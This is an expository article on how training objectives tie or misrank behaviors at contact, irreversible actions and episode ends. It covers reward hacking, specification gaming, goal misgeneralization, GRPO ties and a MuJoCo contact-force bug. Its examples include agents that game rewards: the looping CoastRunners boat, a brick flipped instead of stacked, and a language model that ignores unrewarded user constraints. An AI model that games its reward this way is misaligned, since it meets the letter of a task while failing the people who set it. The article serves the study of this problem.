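# Objectives that leave behavior undetermined at contact, irreversible actions and episode ends

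## Objectives, discontinuous events and ties

A training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning procedure maximizes or minimizes as it adjusts a system. Designers choose an objective to represent a task, but it rarely covers everything they care about. The omissions matter most at abrupt moments, such as when a robot's hand touches an object, a program deletes a file that has no copy, or the period over which training counts results ends. A slight change in behavior at such a moment can greatly change what happens afterwards. If the objective has the same value either way, what the system does depends on something other than the designer's intention, perhaps the random numbers used to start training or an approximation in a simulator. Researchers working on physics simulation, robotics, side effects and language-model agents have all encountered this problem, mostly without referring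 to one another's work.

Many of the examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to the field, defines the usual terms. The agent is the system being trained, and the environment is what it acts on. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in that state. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At each step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the situation is. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, which is the average return over all chance outcomes.

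Later rewards often count for less than earlier ones. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the return from the start of an episode as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, up to the last step,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally.

OpenAI's introduction notes that when several actions tie for best in a state, an optimal policy may choose among them at random. The choice hardly matters in a board game, but it can matter for a robot working beside something breakable.

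### A glass, a shelf and a vase

Suppose a robot arm has 100 steps in which to place a glass on a shelf, next to a vase. At step 100 it earns a reward of 1 if the glass is within 1 cm of its target, and 0 otherwise. No other step earns anything. Without discounting, the expected return of a policy π is then just its chance of success:

J(π) = probability that the glass is within 1 cm of the target at step 100.

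Every policy that always succeeds has J = 1, the maximum. The formula does not account for how hard the glass lands, provided that it does not bounce out of position, or for whether the arm knocks over the vase on the way. It also leaves out anything the arm does after step 100, because the sum has no later terms. The return is 1 whether the arm then lets go and withdraws or sweeps the glass and vase onto the floor.

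In each of these respects the objective is flat, meaning that its value does not change when the behavior does. Flatness is often harmless, and even useful. For example, it doesn't matter whether the arm's elbow bends a little more or less in empty air. Flatness causes problems when it extends across an event, a point where a small change in action produces a jump in what follows.

### Contact, irreversible actions and episode ends

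Contact is the most literal kind of jump. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, reduce what contact does to two effects: it keeps surfaces from passing through each other, and it dissipates energy when they slide. In the idealized case, separated bodies exert no force on each other, and a force between them requires that the gap has closed. With d for the gap and f for the force that pushes the bodies apart, the rule is

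d ≥ 0, f ≥ 0 and d × f = 0,

so that at least one of the two is always zero. Lowering the glass from 3 mm above the shelf to 1 mm produces no force at all. One millimeter more brings it onto the shelf, and its downward motion stops almost at once. Real materials give a little, which makes the switch very steep rather than perfectly sharp.

A discontinuity at contact can make the objective discontinuous too. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, illustrate this with a ball that must be thrown as far as possible past a wall. A throw that barely clears the wall carries on, but one aimed slightly lower hits it, and the distance drops abruptly. They describe many physical systems as smooth regions separated by discontinuities, and argue that their small examples represent harder problems, such as robotic manipulation.

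An action is irreversible if no later sequence of actions can lead back to some earlier state. If the arm nudges the vase, the vase rocks and settles, but a slightly stronger nudge tips it over and breaks it. The small change in force abruptly changes which states can still be reached. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, isolates this effect in a puzzle where an agent must cross a grid to a goal and a box stands in the way. On the shorter path, the agent pushes the box down and cannot move it back. On a longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it back. The reward depends only on reaching the goal, so the two paths tie if delay isn't penalized, and the shorter one scores higher with any discounting.

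The end of an episode abruptly changes what counts toward the reward. In Murphy's account, an episode ends in a terminal state, which leads only to itself and yields zero reward from then on. If the episode ends after step 100, the arm loses its reward when the glass topples at step 100 but keeps it if it moves slightly slower and the glass topples at step 101. In other tasks the agent's own behavior ends the episode, as when a walking robot falls, and one misstep then removes every reward that would have followed.

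### Four ways to miss an event

An objective may contain no term for the event, as with all three omissions in the glass example. The vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room when a vase of water is in its path. Amodei and colleagues observed that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for damaging it, but a robot can damage many other things in a room, and they doubted that anyone could list them all.

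Adding the term may still not help training find the right behavior. Suppose the arm loses 1 for knocking over the vase, and its current path runs through the middle of the vase. If the path shifts by a millimeter, the vase still falls, so the local gradient (the rate at which the objective changes as the policy changes slightly) is zero. The objective has no tie here, since it ranks a standing vase above a fallen one, but a training method that relies only on the effects of small changes cannot use that ranking. Suh and colleagues point out that progress stalls on such a flat region.

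A rare event can also leave behavior undetermined, because it may barely change the average return. Suppose the vase is within reach in one training episode out of 1,000, and the penalty for knocking it over is 1. A policy that always knocks it over then loses at most 0.001 of expected return, so it can still be accepted if training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible score. The effect on the average depends on the event's frequency times its penalty. A penalty of 100 would lower the average by 0.1, which is more than the 0.01 tolerance.

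Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner gets almost as much reward as going to the cheese. Let returns run from 0 to 1, let α be the share of training situations in which the two goals call for different behavior, and let training count as finished once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some policy counts as near-optimal in training even though it always pursues the wrong goal. If such situations make up a share β of those the system meets after training, and pursuing the wrong goal can lower the return by more than C in each, the policy's average loss after training exceeds β × C. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists.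 Whether training finds it depends on the biases of the training method, which the proof does not address, though standard training did produce such policies in their grid-world experiments. This is a near-tie because the objective favors the intended behavior by less than training can detect.

Finally, the objective may be sound on paper while the data pipeline, the code that records episodes and turns them into training targets, drops or miscounts the event. A logging script that discarded the last step of every episode would erase any collision in that step. Mishandled episode ends are a well-documented case. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to a widely used library of training environments, distinguishes termination, where something in the task itself ends the episode, from truncation, where an outside limit cuts it off. Step 100 in the glass task is a termination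 because the scoring rule refers to it. If the arm were instead stocking shelves all day and the programmers cut its experience into 100-step pieces for convenience, each cut would be a truncation.

The difference matters because many algorithms estimate the rewards still to come from the state in which an episode stops. That estimate should be zero after a termination but not after a truncation. Older versions of the library returned a single flag, "done", for both. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many programs treated the two alike, and that in July 2022 only one of the top four tutorials in a web search for a popular algorithm handled them correctly. If the shelf-stocking arm were trained with this mistake, a vase that fell just before the cutoff could block the next day's workspace without the lost rewards being counted. Training would then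 maximize a different objective from the one the designer wrote, and the result may be a tie or something worse.

### Ties and wrong preferences

A tie, or degenerate optimum, exists when two or more behaviors share the best score. A wrong preference exists when an unintended behavior scores above the intended one. In the glass task, a soft landing and a hard landing both earn 1, so they tie. If the reward instead comes on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99, the tie becomes a wrong preference. By Murphy's arithmetic, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so an arm that slams the glass down two steps sooner outscores a gentle one.

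The best-known example of a faulty objective scores the wrong behavior higher than the intended one, rather than leaving the choice between them undetermined. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than anyone can score by completing the course normally.

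*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the boat as an example of the behavior in its title, in which an agent meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. This behavior can occur even when the objective doesn't prefer the wrong outcome, and another of the paper's cases looks more like a tie. A robot meant to stack a red block on a blue one earned reward according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to turn the red block upside down. If the blocks were equally tall, flipping and stacking raised that face by about the same amount, and the robot learned the easier movement.

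The two faults need different repairs. A small added term, such as a slight penalty on landing speed, is enough to break a tie because it makes one of the tied behaviors strictly best. A bonus of that size for finishing the race would not stop the boat from circling, because the bonus would have to exceed the margin by which circling outscores finishing.

Ties are also easily broken. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. If the agent places the glass correctly every time it goes through the vase but fails once in a hundred times when it goes around, the expected returns are 1 and 0.99, and the objective favors breaking the vase. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how general this problem is. It compares a proxy reward, which is used in training, with the true reward that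 the designer has in mind, and calls the two hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom gives 2 for cleaning both, whether or not the robot also cleans the kitchen, and it never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. If the robot has time for all three rooms, cleaning them all still gets the top score, but it ties with cleaning only the attic. If the battery lasts only long enough for either the attic or the other two rooms, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic first.

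Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is available, including randomized ones, a non-constant proxy for a non-constant true reward must either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or reverse some pair. In that setting, such a proxy cannot differ from the true reward only by tying policies that the true reward ranks differently. A proxy like that can exist when the list of policies is finite, under a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this condition in a corrected statement of the theorem.

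Ties have other names in other fields. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, a theoretical study of language-model training, calls them degenerate optima and stresses that where several actions are equally good, a tiny change in reward can switch the policy abruptly. Underspecification is the usual term in machine learning more broadly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply it to training procedures that could return many models with equally good test scores and in effect return an arbitrary one. They distinguish this from structural failures, where the best-scoring model is itself the wrong one, much as a wrong preference differs from a tie.

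Repeating the training with different random seeds, the numbers that start the computer's random choices, can help distinguish structural failures from underspecification. Structural failures should recur in every run, whereas under underspecification, changing the seed alone can alter behavior outside the test set. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in every application they examined, from medical imaging to language processing. If some copies of the arm hit the vase and others miss it, with equal returns, a tie is the likely explanation. Agreement among the copies doesn't rule out a tie, since a training method with a consistent bias would break it the same way every time.

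Ties can also occur between explanations of the data, which statisticians call non-identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a system infers a reward function from human demonstrations or comparisons, several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. This does no harm as long as they all lead to the same behavior. But if people only demonstrate placing glasses on shelves without a vase, a reward function that penalizes broken vases fits the demonstrations no better than one that ignores them, though the two can lead to different behavior on a shelf with a vase.

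## What an optimum leaves open when behaviors tie

When behaviors tie, a tiny change in reward can determine which one is optimal. Xu shows why by tracing the change from the reward to the optimal policy through the optimal value of an action, which is the expected return from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. In each state, an optimal policy picks only actions with the highest optimal value.

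### From reward to policy

Optimal values are stable. Suppose no reward changes by more than δ, and let D be the largest resulting change in any optimal value. An action's value is its immediate reward, which moves by at most δ, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, which moves by at most γD. So

D ≤ δ + γD, and therefore D ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, changing the reward by at most δ at each step changes values by at most 100δ. The same bound holds for an undiscounted episode of 100 steps.

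The set of best actions is less stable. Xu shows that a small enough change in reward can remove tied actions from the set but cannot add a clearly inferior one. The optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if every state has a single best action and still has one under all nearby rewards, but it can jump if actions tie.

To prove this, Xu takes a state with several best actions, raises the value of one by a small amount ε, and works backward to the reward function that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet however small ε is, it makes the favored action the only best one. To stay optimal, a policy that had been choosing another action must switch completely. A policy that chose uniformly at random among m tied actions must still move (m − 1)/m of its probability to the favored one, which is half when m = 2.

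### Tie-breakers and the "clever slacker"

In the glass task, a gentle landing at 0.1 m/s and a slam at 1.0 m/s both earn 1. Subtracting 0.01 times the impact speed gives returns of 0.999 and 0.990, so the gentle landing becomes strictly better. Xu proves that for any two tied actions, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can put either one ahead. An equally small error in a learned reward could therefore favor the slam.

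Xu calls a system a "clever slacker" if it meets the requirements its reward covers and ignores the rest. Suppose the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. A policy that is optimal in training is then strictly worse than the best policy under the true reward if, in some state it reaches, another action is also optimal in training and does better on the missing part. An arm that always slams the glass meets this condition, since it would gain 0.009 by landing gently. An arm that already lands gently does not meet it, so an incomplete reward does no harm if the policy happens to choose the better of the tied actions.

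As evidence, Xu cites Fu and colleagues, who tested language models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. One open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 13.6 to 28.4 percent accuracy on math problems, but the share of its responses that met all of the user's constraints, such as format or length, fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. These scores may reflect a tie, in which the model could have followed the constraints without losing accuracy. Or the constraints may have made the problems harder, in which case ignoring them earned more reward and the objective favored the wrong behavior.

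A tie-breaker also has to be large enough for training to notice. Suppose returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 0.3, about what an arm that misses its target one time in ten would show. Telling the two landings apart at 95 percent confidence then takes about

2 × (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.009)² ≈ 8,500 episodes of each.

Even a test of that size would fail to detect the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 17,400 episodes of each.

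A penalty ten times as large cuts the 8,500 to about 85, but the two landings then differ by 0.09, so the arm would accept a success rate almost nine percentage points lower in order to land gently.

A length penalty that Xu presents as a successful tie-breaker has the same limit. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a language model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token (a word or piece of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The model learned to keep to the requested lengths, and it answered more accurately than a baseline that cut reasoning off at a set length. But a correct answer that misses the requested length by 4,000 tokens earns −0.2, which is less than the 0 earned by a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Once the miss exceeds about 3,300 tokens, the penalty no longer only breaks ties, because it can rank a wrong answer above a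 correct one.

### Entropy regularization

Another remedy, entropy regularization, makes the policy itself change smoothly. It adds a bonus to the reward for acting randomly, weighted by a number α called the temperature. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/α), a rule called softmax. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds of a gentle landing over a slam are exp(0.009/0.01), or about 2.46 to 1, so the arm lands gently about 71 percent of the time. Without the speed penalty, it would do so 50 percent of the time.

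Xu proves that this restores continuity. The bound on values still holds once they include the bonus, and softmax limits how much a change in values can alter the probabilities. Together these imply that, in any state, a reward change of at most δ moves at most

δ / (2α(1 − γ))

of the policy's probability from some actions to others. If the landing is a single choice with nothing after it, γ is 0. The speed penalty changes the reward by at most 0.01, so the bound is 0.5, and the actual shift is 0.21. With γ = 0.99 and the same temperature, the bound passes 1 once δ exceeds 0.0002, after which it guarantees nothing. A policy can be continuous in this sense and still change very steeply.

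The arm still slams the glass 29 percent of the time, which lowers its expected return by 0.0026. A temperature of 0.001 would cut slams to about 1 in 8,000, but it would also make the bound ten times looser.

Choosing randomly among tied behaviors doesn't favor the intended one either. If nine available motions slam the glass down, one sets it down gently, and all ten earn a reward of 1, a softmax policy will slam the glass 90 percent of the time.

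### Where hard contact breaks the assumptions

Xu's theorems assume that the reward varies continuously with state and action, and that a small change in either only slightly changes what is likely to happen next. Hard contact violates the second assumption. In the example from Suh and colleagues, a ball aimed slightly too low hits the wall instead of clearing it. The glass reward violates the first assumption because it drops from 1 to 0 at a distance of 1 cm.

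If the return is not continuous, there may be no best action. Suppose an arm earns slightly more the closer it passes to a vase, but loses 1 if it touches the vase. A smaller gap always earns more, until the gap is zero and the arm collides. The return therefore approaches a limit that no policy reaches, and training pushes the arm ever closer to the vase. If the designer wanted a safety margin, the objective ranks these gaps in the wrong order.

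The bound on values still holds as long as rewards are bounded. The argument compares the highest returns that policies can approach, whether or not any policy reaches them.

All of the theorems hold in a problem with finitely many states and actions. Xu notes that text generation is such a problem, since a model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, and that every function on a finite set counts as continuous. A simulated arm is finite too, because a computer stores its positions and commands to limited precision. But continuity in this sense doesn't prevent neighboring commands from leading to very different outcomes.

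In a finite problem without a tie, small enough reward errors cannot change the best action. If the best action's value exceeds every other's by at least g, the action stays best under any reward change of size δ < g(1 − γ)/2, because each value moves by at most δ/(1 − γ). With the speed penalty, and the landing again treated as a single choice, g is 0.009, so reward errors below 0.0045 cannot change the arm's best choice. In an exact tie g is 0, so even a tiny reward error can change which actions are best.

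### Rare events and average return

As with the vase that is within reach once in 1,000 episodes, a rare event can leave the objective close to a tie. In general, if a careless policy causes an event of cost Δ in a share p of episodes and otherwise earns the same as a careful one, it loses Δ in those episodes and nothing in the rest, so

J(careful) − J(careless) = pΔ.

With a penalty of 1 for breaking the vase, the careful policy's expected return is higher by 0.001. If carelessness improved the ordinary return by 0.002, perhaps by saving time, the objective would wrongly rank the careless policy first.

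Even with no such benefit, detecting the difference takes about 690,000 episodes of each policy at the same standard deviation of 0.3. Raising the penalty to 100 makes the difference 100 times as large, but the occasional large losses add noise, so the comparison still takes about 3,900 episodes of each policy. In those episodes, the careless policy causes the event only about four times. A still larger penalty barely helps because the noise grows along with the difference, so estimating such small probabilities requires other methods.

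### Equal rewards in group-based training

Some training methods learn nothing from an exact tie. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on problems with checkable answers, samples several attempts at the same problem and scores each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero, and standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the objective then has zero gradient, so only a separate regularizer, if there is one, still affects the policy.

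Rewards within a group often tie. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on math problems and found that 28 to 45 percent of groups had practically identical rewards.

Suppose GRPO trains the robot arm, and a group contains four gentle landings and four slams. Without the speed penalty, all eight earn 1, so every advantage is zero. With it, the gentle landings have an advantage of +1 and the slams −1. Their rewards differ by only 0.009, but dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the difference, and it would also amplify tiny random errors in a learned reward. If one of the slams misses the target, the standard deviation rises sharply. The gentle landings then have an advantage of 0.39 and the successful slams 0.36, so the speed penalty has almost no effect.

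*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) relies on this magnification by adding a reward for diverse answers to the reward for accuracy. When all attempts in a group are equally accurate, their rewards differ only in diversity, which then determines which attempts training reinforces.

Other remedies do not break the tie. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, which resamples groups with identical rewards, and GRESO, which tries to predict and skip them. He et al. instead add made-up reward values when computing the mean and standard deviation, which raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. In the group of eight successful landings, this would give every attempt the same positive advantage. On average this favors neither landing, although a single update favors whichever one appeared more often than expected from its current probability.

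*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on math problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. The most effective was to ask the model for deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.9 to 31.5 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 38.7 to 41.2 for one with 4 billion. Although the wrong solutions help a model tell right answers from wrong ones, they don't help it choose among several right answers.

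Extra reward terms can break the tie, but they may not push training in a useful direction. For the larger model, a general-purpose reward model raised the average to 40.2, but a score for reasoning quality lowered it slightly to 38.2 and a score for diverse responses lowered it to 35.1.

### What settles a tie in practice

When the objective doesn't choose, the starting point often does. Language-model training usually begins from a pretrained model, and many objectives subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for such an objective, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses the same formula:

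new probability of a response ∝ initial probability × exp(reward / β).

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their initial ratio. If the robot arm starts out slamming the glass nine times as often as it lands gently, and both earn 1, the ratio is the same after training. A tie-breaker that is ample in theory can be too weak to overcome the initial ratio. With the speed penalty and β = 0.01, gentle landings rise only from 10 to 21 percent. Reaching 50 percent would take a reward difference of 0.022 instead of 0.009.

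Training without an explicit penalty can have a similar bias. Policy gradient methods sample from the current policy and make high-scoring samples more likely. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, these methods converge to the optimal policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence. In the glass example, that policy also keeps the nine-to-one ratio.

Experiments described in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) support this indirectly. A model's loss of earlier skills closely tracked its KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96). At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of those skills than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. But the experiments did not test how models choose between tied actions at an event.

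A robot policy trained from scratch has no pretrained habits, so its random starting parameters and the random actions it tries matter more. According to Xu, updating on small random batches adds constant noise to training, which can break a tie between behaviors and make runs differ.

Noise can also remove a tie. If random disturbances to the arm make a fast glass bounce off target more often than a slow one, landing gently earns more reward during training. The tie may return when the designer switches the disturbances off, but the arm has already learned to land gently.

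### What behavior reveals about the reward

When a system infers a reward from someone's behavior, the behavior can also leave parts of the reward undetermined. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a policy can earn the highest possible return while making bad choices in states it never reaches. Watching such a policy therefore reveals little about the rewards in those states.

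In their study of reward learning, Skalse and colleagues showed that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, even unlimited recordings of an optimal policy leave the reward almost unconstrained in states that the policy could reach but doesn't. The main restriction is that going to those states must not be better under that reward than what the policy did. A demonstrator who never goes near the vase therefore reveals almost as little about it as one who works without a vase.

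A demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does. If every action has some chance of occurring, the demonstrator eventually visits every reachable state, so unlimited recordings would leave behavior entirely unconstrained only in situations that cannot occur. A real data set is finite and may still contain no example of a rare mistake.

Ties hide information even in states the demonstrator visits. Skalse and Abate prove that if an optimal policy uses only some of the tied actions, it does not reveal which actions are optimal. A person who always sets the glass down gently may consider slamming it worse or equally good.

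A learned reward may also fail when the physics changes. Suppose a push topples the vase half the time during the demonstrations. A reward of +1 when it stays up and −1 when it falls then averages 0, the same as a reward of 0 for both outcomes, so both fit the same behavior. If a narrower vase falls 90 percent of the time, the first reward averages −0.8 and the second is still 0. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics differ in even one state, reward functions that fit the same behavior can be as far apart in the new setting as the paper's distance measure allows.

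These are all ties between explanations, but reward learning can also produce a wrong preference. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider people who choose an option partly for what it will lead to. If the learning method attributes the whole choice to the option itself, it rewards the means as well as the end. In their example, an agent must pass through a state with a reward of −1 to reach a large reward, and then wait a long time before it can try again. Even slightly confusing means with ends can make staying in the negative-reward state forever optimal under the learned reward, although this is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

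## Rewards that do not say how contact should happen

Rewards for robots that handle objects or walk usually depend on positions and speeds, which a simulator provides directly. The designer expects the right contact to follow, assuming, for example, that if a brick is high above the table, the gripper must be holding it. That assumption is sometimes wrong, and a reward that does measure contact can also fail if the software computes it wrongly.

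### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained the simulated arm that flipped a brick instead of stacking it. Its task was to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and place it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, because random movements almost never produce a stack, so they added rewards for the earlier stages. At each step the arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked. The second reward was for grasping, but it measured only the brick's height, because Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

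One draft of these rewards measured height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was the bottom face.

The reward accumulates at every step, so a quicker movement earns more. Flipping would tie with stacking if only the final height of that face counted. Suppose that an episode lasts 150 steps, that flipping takes 20 steps and lifting takes 40, and that each then earns 0.25 per step. Flipping returns 130 × 0.25 = 32.5 and lifting returns 27.5, so the grasping reward is higher for the wrong movement. Stacking still earns the most under the full set of rewards, since an arm that lifts the brick by step 40 and stacks it by step 100 earns 60 × 0.25 + 50 × 1 = 65.

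A small tie-breaker would not fix this, because it would have to outweigh the time saved. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of the goal, in which the red brick's top face is above its bottom face, which is aligned with the top of the blue brick.

Popov and colleagues also report an arm that gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The grasping reward alone does not discourage this, because every grip that lifts the brick earns 0.25. Another arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. With n steps left, holding on earns 0.25n, while a stacking attempt that succeeds with probability p earns about p × n, if a failed attempt earns nothing more. The arm therefore earns more by holding on when its attempts would succeed less than about a quarter of the time.

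Changing where episodes start can make the intermediate rewards unnecessary. When Popov and colleagues started each episode at a random point along a successful run, the arm learned the whole task from the stacking reward alone.

Such mistakes are common even in simple tasks without contact. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward for a grid world in which an agent must eat as often as possible but cannot eat while thirsty. In 53 percent of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward departed significantly from the task. The experts tended to judge each situation on its own, whereas training maximizes the sum of rewards over time. The same mismatch occurred with the arm that did not let go.

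### Scoring how a peg fits

A reward can also leave out the orientation that contact requires. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated arm to insert round and rectangular pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. A common reward for such tasks measures how far a few points on the peg, called keypoints, are from their target positions. If all the keypoints lie along the peg's long axis, turning the peg about that axis moves none of them. A rectangular peg turned 45 degrees above its hole then scores the same as one aligned with the hole, although only the aligned peg can go in.

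Before contact, the objective scores different ways of holding the peg equally, so it doesn't indicate which way to turn it. On contact, a peg turned the wrong way stops at the rim, so its keypoints never reach their targets and the arm misses the bonus of 10 for completing the insertion. The objective therefore ranks the final outcomes correctly.

Spreading the keypoints over three axes removes the tie but also penalizes rotations that don't affect the fit. A round peg fits at any angle, and a rectangular one fits equally well after a half turn, but these rotations move the off-axis keypoints and lower the reward.

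Tang and colleagues instead used signed distance, the distance from a point to a surface, with opposite signs inside and outside. They took 1,000 points on the surface of the peg in its current position and looked up each point's signed distance to the surface of the same peg when fully inserted. If the two surfaces coincide, every distance is zero. Turning a round peg keeps the distances at zero, as does a half turn of a rectangular one, but turning a rectangular peg a few degrees pushes its corners outside the target surface. The reward therefore ignores only the rotations that make no difference to the fit. The paper's text describes combining the distances as a root mean square, but its tables give the reward as minus the logarithm of their mean.

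The paper compared this reward with both kinds of keypoints and with chamfer distance, which matches each point in one set to the nearest point in another. All four versions used the paper's curriculum and its correction for interpenetration. The resulting policies were tested in simulation over five random seeds, with 1,000 trials per seed.

| Reward | Full insertion | At least partial insertion | Position error | Rotation error |
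|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints on one axis | 15.4% | 64.4% | 16.3 mm | 8.6° |
| Keypoints on three axes | 54.2% | 83.8% | 11.7 mm | 7.6° |
| Chamfer distance | 1.8% | 47.8% | 31.0 mm | 57° |
| Signed distance | 88.6% | 96.6% | 3.8 mm | 4.9° |

Removing the tie probably explains only part of signed distance's large lead. Keypoints on three axes leave no rotation undetermined, but they still finished 34 percentage points behind. Their rotation error was only one degree smaller than that of keypoints on one axis. The sockets were never turned more than 5 degrees either way during training, so there was little rotation to get wrong. The tie also can't explain failures with round pegs, which fit at any angle. If half the trials used round pegs and rotation were the only problem, keypoints on one axis should have succeeded about 44 percent of the time, half the rate for signed distance.

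The logarithm may also matter. With it, an improvement from 2 mm to 1 mm raises the reward as much as one from 20 mm to 10 mm, so the reward stays steep over the last millimeters. None of the other three formulas has this property.

### A contact cost that was always zero

None of those four rewards measures force. Two standard test environments for simulated walking, Ant (a four-legged robot) and Humanoid, do include a penalty on contact force, but for years many researchers trained in them without it. Both environments run on the MuJoCo physics simulator and belong to Gym, a library that OpenAI started and that continues as Gymnasium.

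Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the current documentation, gives the reward at each step as

1 for staying upright + forward speed − 0.5 × (size of action)² − contact cost,

where the contact cost is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared contact forces and torques. The software first clips each of these 78 values to between −1 and 1, so the cost cannot exceed 0.039 per step. Moving 4 cm per second faster would make up for that. At this size the cost is a tie-breaker between gaits of nearly equal speed. Clipping also makes it flat for hard impacts, since a value that has passed 1 costs no more however much it grows.

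Before version 2.0, MuJoCo computed contact forces by default. Version 2.0 did not, but the Ant and Humanoid environments kept reading the empty field for both the robot's observations and the contact cost. In June 2019, the GitHub user pratikac (2019) reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of the 111 numbers in Ant's state were always zero, even when the robot was touching the ground. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid and pointed out that it changed the reward.

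The maintainers' first fix was to require the older simulator. Users in the pratikac thread then debated what this meant for published results. One argued that comparisons within one MuJoCo version were still valid. Another worried that a method might beat a rival under version 2.0 but lose to it under 1.5.

*Fix gym rewards by automatically evaluating cfrc_ext*, a GitHub proposal to compute the missing contact forces automatically, says that many people kept using the newer simulator. In February 2022, JamesKCS reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that 10 million random steps produced no nonzero forces. With MuJoCo 1.5, the forces were nonzero again, and many reached the upper or lower clipping limit.

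Version 4 of the environments fixed the contact forces but left them out of both the observations and the reward by default. The maintainers chose this default because an experiment seemed to show that observing the forces made training worse. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* reproduces a bug report pointing out that the two sides of that experiment had used different reward functions. In December 2022 a maintainer agreed that the justification was wrong. Version 5, which the Farama Foundation released with Gymnasium 1.0, includes the contact cost unless the user sets its weight to zero.

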